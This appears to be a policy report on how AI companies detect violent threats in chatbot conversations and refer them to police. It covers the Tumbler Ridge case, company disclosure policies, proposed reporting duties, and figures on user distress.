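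Providers thus monitor and report sanctions breaches, but few public counts of them exist. NCMEC publishes how many CSAM reports each company files, whereas a company's reports to OFAC normally become public only if a settlement follows. Anthropic's total of banned accounts is not broken down, so it doesn't show how many were banned for sanctions breaches.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader mandate that might have produced better records. It would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The comment period closed that April, and Okhodjaev had found no final rule as of summer 2026.

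There is even less evidence on whether screening customers takes resources away from monitoring what they do. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, but it does not say how many people moved. Outsiders could compare the resources spent on screening and monitoring only if OpenAI and Anthropic published staffing or spending figures for each.

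## How do AI companies decide whether to report a threat of violence?

American law allows a provider to warn the police about a threat to somebody's life but does not require it to. OpenAI and Anthropic look for such threats anyway, using automated systems that flag conversations for human reviewers. Each company sets its own threshold for telling the police and can change it without asking anyone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found the user eight months before the attack but did not tell the police because its threshold had not been met.

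### The account that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's automated system flagged the killer's account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers found the user had broken OpenAI's rules and that the company banned the account that month. But the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral to the police. Some staff wanted to call the police, but the company's leadership decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

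The user had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI runs a system to catch banned users who come back, but it missed the second account. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user shot dead eight people, wounded roughly 25 others and killed herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI found the second account after the killer's name became public and gave the police that account too.

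Detection and escalation to human review therefore both worked on the account that OpenAI banned. OpenAI did not alert the police because of where it had set its threshold for reporting, as Cheon and colleagues also conclude. Detection failed on the second account, but nobody outside the company and the investigation knows what the user wrote there. As of late February, OpenAI had not given the chat logs to the Canadian government or the public. Outsiders would need the logs to judge whether the reviewers applied the threshold correctly, but even then nobody could be sure that a warning would have prevented the attack.

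### Why a company might set a high threshold

OpenAI argued that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and intrude on users' privacy, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The size of the service makes this a serious problem. No company publishes its error rates, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000 will flag 450 planners and about 500,000 harmless users. If human reviewers then misjudge 1% of those harmless users, the company will report 5,000 innocent people to the police, more than ten for every planner flagged. Any search for something so rare will produce far more false alarms than real cases unless the review is very strict.

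Michael Geist, a professor of internet law at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable" from what he had heard. He compared chatbots to email, which few people would want Google to monitor and report on. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell a chatbot, especially people with mental health problems.

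A low threshold for reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. They concede that this evidence is an analogy, since it concerns surveillance by governments, not chatbot companies.

A high threshold for reporting misses people who are serious about violence but vague about their plans. Someone who writes for days about shooting people without naming a place or a date may be writing fiction, venting or preparing an attack, and a rule that requires "imminent planning" would not trigger a report in any of these cases.

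### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February 2026, and the justice minister threatened legislation if the company did not change its approach. O'Leary sent the letter two days later, announcing that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence is imminent. OpenAI did not refer the account it banned in June 2025, but under the new criteria it would have done so based on the same messages.

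OpenAI had started revising its criteria several months before the letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A company that loosens its threshold could also recheck accounts it has already banned for violence, since some might now qualify for a referral. OpenAI did not list this step in the letter, but it did promise a direct contact point with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. It also promised to direct distressed users to local help.

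OpenAI's public wording also changed. In August 2025, two months after the ban, *Helping people when they need it most* stated that the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, is firmer, stating that OpenAI notifies the police whenever a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI can still withdraw this stated practice.

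According to the April notice, trained reviewers look at the flagged messages, the rest of the conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, which matter more now than they did under the old rule. The risk must still be imminent, but the user need not have said when the attack will happen, so reviewers have to infer the timing from other evidence. Cheon and colleagues warn that the change could lead OpenAI to report people for what they might do rather than for a plan they have revealed. They would normally limit referrals to imminent risks with an identifiable target, but would make an exception for users who reveal concrete preparations,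 such as buying a gun for an attack, without giving a date or a victim. In those cases, a person would first have to confirm that the user intended an attack and could realistically carry it out. Whether this exception would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account depends on what the unpublished logs contain.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further changes, this time to ChatGPT's answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the chatbot will give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, and will respond more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. These changes may make ChatGPT less useful to an attacker, but they do not affect whether anyone reports a threat to the police.

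### Referrals that led to arrests

In 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant, he described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym. He said he would shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, and after human review the company reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff's office. Detectives compared the records with texts he had sent the woman, found the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May.

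He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for two of them. 박 (2026), in the South Korean news site report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, adds that he had told ChatGPT he owned several guns but his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI could not have checked from the conversation whether he owned guns. The police could investigate him and also had the victim's account of his behaviour, which is a good reason to involve them when a threat is this specific.

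Anthropic's referral in September 2026 was based on much less text. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the woman first threatened to "shoot up" the sheriff's office at 5:10 am on 26 September. Early the next morning she wrote that she had got a new gun. Her messages named a target and a weapon, and in the first she said she would attack at once. She faces a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison.

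The woman told the police that she used Claude like a diary. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats apply only if the writer sent the threat to another person or another person could view it, so a court may have to decide whether words written only to an AI count. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's reviewers could read the messages. If a court accepted that argument, the monitoring meant to prevent an attack would also help make her messages a crime. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review such cases separately before the state punishes someone for the conversation itself, as opposed to using it as evidence of another crime.

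These users were more explicit than the Tumbler Ridge killer seems to have been, so their cases don't show whether companies now catch vaguer threats. Most referrals never become news. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counts the Anthropic case as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. In October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or about two a day. This was its first public count, and it gave no breakdown. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI also gave no baseline, so nobody can tell whether the looser criteria increased the number.

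### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues asked when a company would be justified in reporting a private conversation, and whether companies' public documents meet those conditions. They began with three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, and California's rules for psychotherapists. From these and their own ethical judgement they drew up eight criteria:

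1. The harm is serious and threatens life or physical safety.
2. It is about to happen.
3. The target is identifiable.
4. A person decides, on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts matter.
5. The recipient suits the risk, so that the police do not receive cases of self-harm.
6. The company passes on only the information needed.
7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user.
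8. The company explains its procedure in advance and tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed.

The paper treats serious harm as essential because all three sets of rules require it. It allows narrow exceptions to the requirement of an identifiable target, which appears only in California's rules. Although all three sets of rules require imminence in some form, the paper allows exceptions to that too, because a strict requirement would miss a person who has prepared an attack but not chosen a date. The exception for imminence is based on a moral judgement rather than the law.

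In October 2026 the authors collected 27 public documents from six companies, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices. Three authors independently judged each company on eight points. These were the first six criteria and the eighth, which they split into notice before and after a referral. They left out the seventh, which only the state can meet. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements (85%), and two of the three agreed on each of the others. They used the same guidelines, so this agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but not that the guidelines are right.

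| Company | Grounds for disclosure | Does a person decide? | Recipient | Limit on information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, per its safety notice | Yes | Police | None |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud, rights and property | Unclear | Police, government and others | None |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, but also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Unclear | Police | "Limited information" |
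| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Unclear | Police, government and others | None |
| xAI | Personal safety, rights and property | Unclear | Unnamed | None |
| Google | Safety, rights and property | Unclear | Unnamed | None |

Only OpenAI limited referrals to risks to life or physical safety, and only OpenAI required the risk to be imminent. It was also the only company to say that people decide whether to refer a case and that it was not sending self-harm cases to the police.

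OpenAI's lead depends on which of its documents governs. Its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, still lets it share conversations with governments to protect its rights and property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. At first, all three evaluators treated this broad policy as setting the real scope of OpenAI's referrals. They then adopted a rule that a document specifically about referrals overrides a general one, and rejudged seven of the 48 points. Under the first reading, no company limits referrals to threats to life or safety. The April notice is the better guide to what OpenAI intends, but the company has never promised that the notice overrides the privacy policy.

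Anthropic's Florida referral caused the same confusion. Dellinger attributed the referral to an exception for "imminent physical harm or death" in Anthropic's policy on government requests. Cheon and colleagues think this exception applies only when the authorities have asked for data. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Downing's article, which instead cites Anthropic's privacy policy. That policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property and does not mention imminence. The woman's messages probably met both standards, but a user who made a less urgent threat, or threatened only property, could not tell which one applied.

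Regardless of the order of the documents, no company required an identifiable target, published the specific facts that decide a referral, or promised to tell users afterwards that it had reported them. Five of the six do have a policy of notifying users when a government requests their data. If a company reports a harmless user and the police take no action, the user may never find out about the report or have a chance to contest it.

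Companies may have good reasons to keep the rules loose. They cannot predict every kind of danger, so a narrow rule could miss a real attack, and attackers might learn from a very detailed rule what to avoid writing. Cheon and colleagues ask only for the factors that reviewers weigh, such as target, means and preparation, not for how the detection system works. They point out that OpenAI is already more specific about Trusted Contact, a feature that alerts a person chosen by the user to signs of possible self-harm. OpenAI says that trained staff review every alert before it goes out, that they aim to do so in under an hour, and that the alert contains no chat transcript.

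The study covers only what companies publish. Google and xAI may have strict internal rules that they have never described, and OpenAI may not always follow its own.

### Threats compared with child abuse reports

When a provider finds apparent CSAM, the law already settles most of the questions that OpenAI's staff argued over in June 2025. The provider must report it whether or not a child is in immediate danger, so reviewers do not have to predict what the user will do next.

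Reports of child sexual abuse material go to NCMEC, but a company that finds a threat of violence has to choose whom to tell. OpenAI promised a direct contact point with the Canadian police only after the Tumbler Ridge attack. In the analyst's case, OpenAI reported to the FBI, which then had to pass the records to the local sheriff's office.

NCMEC's form leaves much to the provider's discretion, but it gives every company the same fields to fill in. No equivalent national form exists for threats, so one company could send a few relevant messages and another a user's entire history. Only Microsoft indicates that it would limit what it sends.

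The difference between public figures on child safety and on violent threats is just as large. Yearly counts of child safety reports are available for each company, but Anthropic gives no figure for its referrals of violent threats. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement and does not count warnings that Anthropic volunteers. OpenAI made an average of about 63,000 child safety reports a quarter in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its count of police referrals for the third quarter. The ratio does not show how much effort OpenAI puts into addressing each harm, because software can match a known image instantly, while a threat may take several people to assess.

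The biggest difference is in the penalties. A provider that knowingly fails to report CSAM risks a heavy fine, but no US statute imposes a fine for failing to report a threat. Under the simple cost model that explains defensive reporting, a company facing no fine would never file a report. OpenAI still made 200 referrals, so other motives matter. Plausible motives include the outcry over Tumbler Ridge, the threat of legislation, the risk of lawsuits and the staff's wish to prevent a killing.

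Companies face no fine for failing to report a threat, so they have less reason to report doubtful threats than doubtful images, but they may report too few threats. Nobody can yet measure over-reporting or under-reporting. According to 新浪网's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news item, OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026 and including how well its safeguards work. A count of referrals alone would leave out cases like the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI reviewed and decided not to refer.

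## What would a legal duty to report threats do?

Neither Canada nor the United States requires an AI company to warn the police about a user who seems likely to kill somebody. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, politicians and academics have called for such a duty, and victims have argued in court that California law already imposes one. A narrow duty would mostly compel reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already make. A broad duty would lead companies to report more dangerous people to the police, along with a much larger number of harmless people.

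### What legislators have proposed

In 2021, the Canadian government considered requiring online services to report to the police, but it dropped the idea after strong objections. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, recalled this in a February 2026 story on the website of the Canadian radio station CKOM.

The government's current bill does not revive the idea. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, would regulate chatbots as a separate category. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available, but the company would not have to tell the police. The same rule covers suicide and self-harm.

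Each company would, however, have to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would set out the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that a user might kill or seriously injure someone, and would state how many notifications it had made and to which forces. The public version would leave out trade secrets and the circumstances of each notification. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty for violations at C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

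British Columbia's premier had wanted a consistent national threshold for reporting threats. The province's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Most public attention has gone instead to the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. On 1 December, the minister responsible raised the possibility there of extending it to gaming platforms (Collins, 2026, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant this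 bill or another. Even if Parliament passes C-34 quickly, DLA Piper expects some of its provisions may take years to come into force.

Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. These penalties would punish a company for its chatbot's part in a crime, not for failing to report a user. Van Dort proposes a reporting mandate modelled on the one for CSAM. Providers would report serious threats to a tipline, which would consult experts on whether to involve the police.

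### A therapist's duty, applied to chatbots

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a consultant's analysis of the complaint, describes it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The province wants OpenAI to pay for public costs such as policing, mental health care and a replacement school. It also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

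British Columbia passed special statutes to recover its costs from the tobacco and opioid industries. Its case against OpenAI relies instead on California's general negligence law, starting with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision about a psychotherapist.

In that case, a patient at a university hospital told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the therapist could easily have identified her. The therapist alerted the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and the man killed her. American law does not usually oblige people to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but the California Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It held that a therapist who concludes, or by the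 standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient seriously endangers another person must take reasonable care to protect the victim.

California's legislature later narrowed the rule. A therapist is now liable for failing to protect somebody only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

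British Columbia argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because its reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and its leaders overruled them. It adds that OpenAI publicly promised to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. Both arguments are easier to make against a company that looks for threats, so if courts accepted them, a cautious company might review fewer conversations or promise the public less. The original *Tarasoff* decision limited this problem for therapists by also making them liable for dangers they should have recognised, but the legislature's narrower rule removed that liability. A court that wanted to revive it for AI companies would have no agreed professional standard for judging what they should have recognised.

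OpenAI first argued that the families' cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A Canadian court would not have to follow *Tarasoff*. In a motion that became public on 7 December, OpenAI also denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

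OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's responses, saying the chatbot refused the Tumbler Ridge killer's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs could use the same figures to argue that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected a problem. But a chatbot can refuse a request without any employee learning of it, so the refusals alone do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew how dangerous she was.

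### How well does the comparison hold?

A therapist takes on a patient and is trained to assess them in person, whereas no employee reads most chatbot conversations. An AI company's position becomes more like a therapist's once its reviewers have read a user's messages and formed a view about that user. The company then knows something specific that it can act on, though it still cannot examine or treat the user. A narrow *Tarasoff* rule for AI companies would therefore apply only after a human reviewer had concluded that a user seriously threatened an identifiable person.

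Lack of context is a harder problem. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that professionals assess a threat by combining what a person says with their psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. OpenAI had only the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations. The police had visited the killer's home on mental health calls and had once seized guns there, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned. Diab concludes that AI companies are badly placed to predict violence. But these facts also support reporting, because the police could have combined the messages with what they already knew. His objection is therefore strongest if companies would send too many reports for the police to investigate properly.

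A duty limited to threats against an identifiable victim would exclude many of the cases that prompted calls for a duty. The Florida analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend clearly meets the test, and OpenAI reported him though it had no duty to. The woman who threatened a sheriff's office named a target, but a court might question whether a building full of people is an identifiable victim. Public accounts of the Tumbler Ridge killer's messages, which OpenAI flagged in June 2025, mention gun violence scenarios but no named target, so such a duty might not have required OpenAI to report the killer.

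Laidlaw said a legal baseline set by statute is "not going to differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. She would like the police to investigate serious concerns even when an attack is not imminent, but does not know how to write that into law without making companies report every suspicion.

### How many harmless people for each real threat?

The earlier example of a chatbot with 500 million users can be extended to show what a legal duty would change. Keep its detector, which flags 90% of planners and 0.1% of everyone else, but double the service to a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning a serious attack in a given year. If f is the share of harmless users flagged, b the share of users who are planners and s the share of planners flagged, then the number of harmless users flagged for each planner is about

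f ÷ (b × s) = 0.001 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.9) ≈ 1,100.

Human review greatly reduces this number. Under the table's assumptions, ordinary reviewers pass on 80% of the planners they see and 1% of the harmless users. Reviewers who fear a penalty for missing a threat pass on 95% of planners and 10% of harmless users. A stricter detector flags only 60% of planners and 0.01% of harmless users.

| How the company decides whom to report | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Harmless users per planner |
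|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag, with no review | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1,111 |
| Ordinary human review | 720 | 10,000 | 14 |
| Review under threat of a penalty | 855 | 100,000 | 117 |
| Stricter detector and ordinary review | 480 | 1,000 | 2 |

A reporting duty with a fine for missed threats could move a company from the second row to the third, because the fine encourages defensive reporting. The police would learn of 135 more planners and 90,000 more harmless people, or 667 harmless people for each additional planner. The stricter detector spares nearly all harmless users but misses more than half the planners.

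The results depend heavily on these invented rates. If attack planners were ten times rarer, every ratio in the last column would be ten times higher. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year, are closest to the total in the bottom row. That could mean OpenAI filters strictly or that real threats are rarer than the example assumes. The number of referrals does not show how many were justified.

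### What a duty could improve

A user's chance of being reported now depends partly on which chatbot they choose. OpenAI claims that the Tumbler Ridge killer disliked ChatGPT's more cautious answers and said she would use another AI tool, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A common reporting threshold would still apply when a user switched companies, but it would help only if the new company was also looking for threats.

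A statute could also give companies clearer legal protection. A provider that reports CSAM has broad immunity from lawsuits, whereas one that reports a threat relies on its honest belief that there is an emergency, under the Stored Communications Act, which may not cover chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the killer's conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found on 3 December that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Her finding concerned only what OpenAI had shown in a dispute over sealing, so other courts may still decide that the Act applies.

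Bélisle-Pipon (2026), a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, makes the case for accountability in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*. He argues that under its looser criteria, OpenAI still makes the same private decision, only with "a faster trigger". He wants Parliament to set the threshold with advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and the police. But he also warns against "surveillance substitution", in which companies monitor their users more closely while nobody regulates how the models respond to violent ideas. A reporting duty alone would not regulate those responses.

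### What a duty could make worse

Diab and Laidlaw both expect that a broad duty would overload the police. In the example, ordinary review produces 10,720 reports a year. If each took the police ten hours, the work would occupy about 54 full-time officers across all the countries the service covers, which seems manageable. The 100,855 reports in the third row would occupy about 500. These totals are for one company, and the work would be spread unevenly. A small rural force could struggle with a few urgent reports in one week.

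Each report also carries a risk for the person it concerns. Van Dort notes that the arrival of police can startle someone, and that the situation can then escalate and leave people seriously hurt. She thinks expert screening would reduce the danger but not remove it. There are no figures on how often police visits prompted by chatbot reports end badly.

The most-researched objection is that people in distress would say less if they expected to be reported. Almost none of that research is about chatbots, and Bélisle-Pipon observes that nobody has studied the effect on people who seek help from them.

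The closest evidence about a duty to warn comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted different duties for therapists at different times, and found that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Edwards measured homicides and not what patients said, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The result may not apply to chatbots, because they do not provide the treatment that a silent patient would lose.

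Studies of government surveillance offer a looser analogy. The drop in Wikipedia reading after Edward Snowden's disclosures is one example, and Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* found a similar drop in Google searches for terms that users thought might get them into trouble. These studies show that people change what they look up when they think the state is watching, but not whether a lonely or angry person would stop confiding in a chatbot, or whether stopping would make that person more likely to hurt somebody.

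Some of this effect may already exist, because OpenAI and Anthropic report users voluntarily and newspapers cover the arrests. A new duty might add little further silence if it mostly required what providers already do, and more if people came to believe that any dark remark could bring the police.

### How the wording would change what companies look for

A law could require a report only when a conversation reveals a crime that threatens somebody's life. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach for hosting services. Lawyers know how to apply such a test, but it fits chatbots poorly because some laws against threats do not cover words that nobody else was meant to read. Companies would probably tune their detectors to explicit statements and pay less attention to vague ones. If the duty also depended on actual knowledge, a company could reduce its legal risk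 by having staff read fewer flagged conversations.

An independent triage body would have the opposite effect. Because its experts would make the difficult decisions, companies could refer vaguer cases to it and would have more reason to look for them. The body could also notice when two companies reported the same person, and tell companies which of their reports had been useful. Banks in Canada already report suspicious transactions to a central agency that decides what the police receive. Diab accepts that this model could reduce over-reporting to the police, but objects that the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations and see only fragments of a person's life. It would also need enough staff to review the reports, most of which it would discard.

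Parliament could instead require companies to have a process, such as trained reviewers, written criteria and a deadline for urgent cases, and let them decide which cases to report. A company would then face a penalty for lacking a proper procedure rather than for misjudging one user, so it would have less reason to report doubtful cases just to protect itself. Bill C-34 would only require companies to disclose whatever process they have. Its safety plans would still include regular counts of police notifications and information about the staff assigned to the bill's safety duties, neither of which companies now have to publish.

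The bill's rule on interrupting conversations may change what companies look for more than its rule on disclosure does. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that companies would have no general duty to search for harmful content. But a chatbot must interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill, so in practice every regulated chatbot would need a system to detect that intention. The company could still choose not to show the results to its staff. The interruption would also alert the user, who might turn to a crisis service or move to another chatbot.

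Any of these laws could exclude self-harm from police reports, as OpenAI does now. That would keep officers away from people who need medical help, and might make those people less afraid to ask for it. Companies would need detectors and reviewers to separate danger to oneself from danger to others, which is difficult when the same user expresses both. The Florida analyst spoke of shooting his former girlfriend and then himself, so an exclusion would have to apply only to users who threaten nobody else.

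## Which harms to users go uncounted?

OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police, and no American law requires an AI company to report individual cases to anyone else. The law also doesn't require reports about users who lose touch with reality, come to depend on a chatbot or live with a violent partner. Companies look for some of these harms, especially suicide, but the best public figures are a set of estimates OpenAI released in 2025 and a calculation outside researchers based on them. The first regular count is due in California in 2027 and will cover how often chatbots refer users to a crisis service.

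The table describes the position in the United States in December 2026.

| Harm | Duty on AI providers | Do providers say they monitor it? | Public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis protocol for companion chatbots in California, New York and other states | Yes | One estimate by OpenAI; yearly counts of crisis referrals from 2027 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | No specific duty | OpenAI does | One estimate by OpenAI |
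| Emotional dependence | Limits in a few states, mainly for children | OpenAI does | One estimate by OpenAI |
| Domestic abuse | No specific duty | Little public information | No regular figure |
| Fraud | No duty to report users | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic | Case studies but no regular total |
| Harassment | No specific duty | Company rules forbid it; the extent of monitoring is unclear | No regular figure |
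| Intimate images of adults | Removal on request, for platforms that host users' content | xAI says it blocks some images | No regular figure |

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

Later researchers have relied on estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

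OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked clinicians to check the definitions, and estimated how much real traffic matched them. They accepted some false alarms because a stricter search would have missed too many real cases. OpenAI did not give the error rate, and it warned that small changes in method could greatly change such low figures. Some users fit more than one category, so adding the three shares would count them more than once. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

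These figures describe people who seem to be in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. They do not show whether ChatGPT helped them, made no difference or made things worse.

The estimates are also more than a year old. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) still cited them in November 2026. OpenAI has said that later measurements may not be comparable. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may include newer ones.

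OpenAI's choice of what to measure only partly fits the thesis about reporting mandates. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company two months before it published the figures, and California's governor signed a law on chatbots and suicide two weeks before publication. Either event could have prompted OpenAI to publish a figure on suicide. But OpenAI also measured psychosis and emotional reliance, which the California law did not mention, and added both to the standard safety tests for its future models.

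### How often do chatbots make things worse?

OpenAI also tested its models' replies on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to provoke bad replies, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. For ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that replies breaking the guidelines fell by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

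In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many times a year American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found no public source with complete data.

The partial sources gave very different counts for 2025. An OECD database of news reports gave four cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database, which also collects news reports, gave between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for 2024. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one of which was OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users. Publishing a figure can therefore make a company look far more dangerous in such a database than companies that don't.

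The researchers themselves estimated that about 4 million conversations went badly in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. They started with the number of Americans using any chatbot each week and assumed that 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation. They then multiplied by the share of replies they assumed were bad, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On these assumptions, relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as a "mitigating" trend, in which each conversation is less risky but more people are exposed. After allowing for uncertainty, they give that classification a weight of only 59%.

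Both totals are probably too high, because the shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. The researchers also applied the 0.15% to every company and every month, so the tripling reflects only growth in the number of users. The paper acknowledges that companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, could have very different rates. Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Any large provider could replace most of these assumptions with a sample from its own logs.

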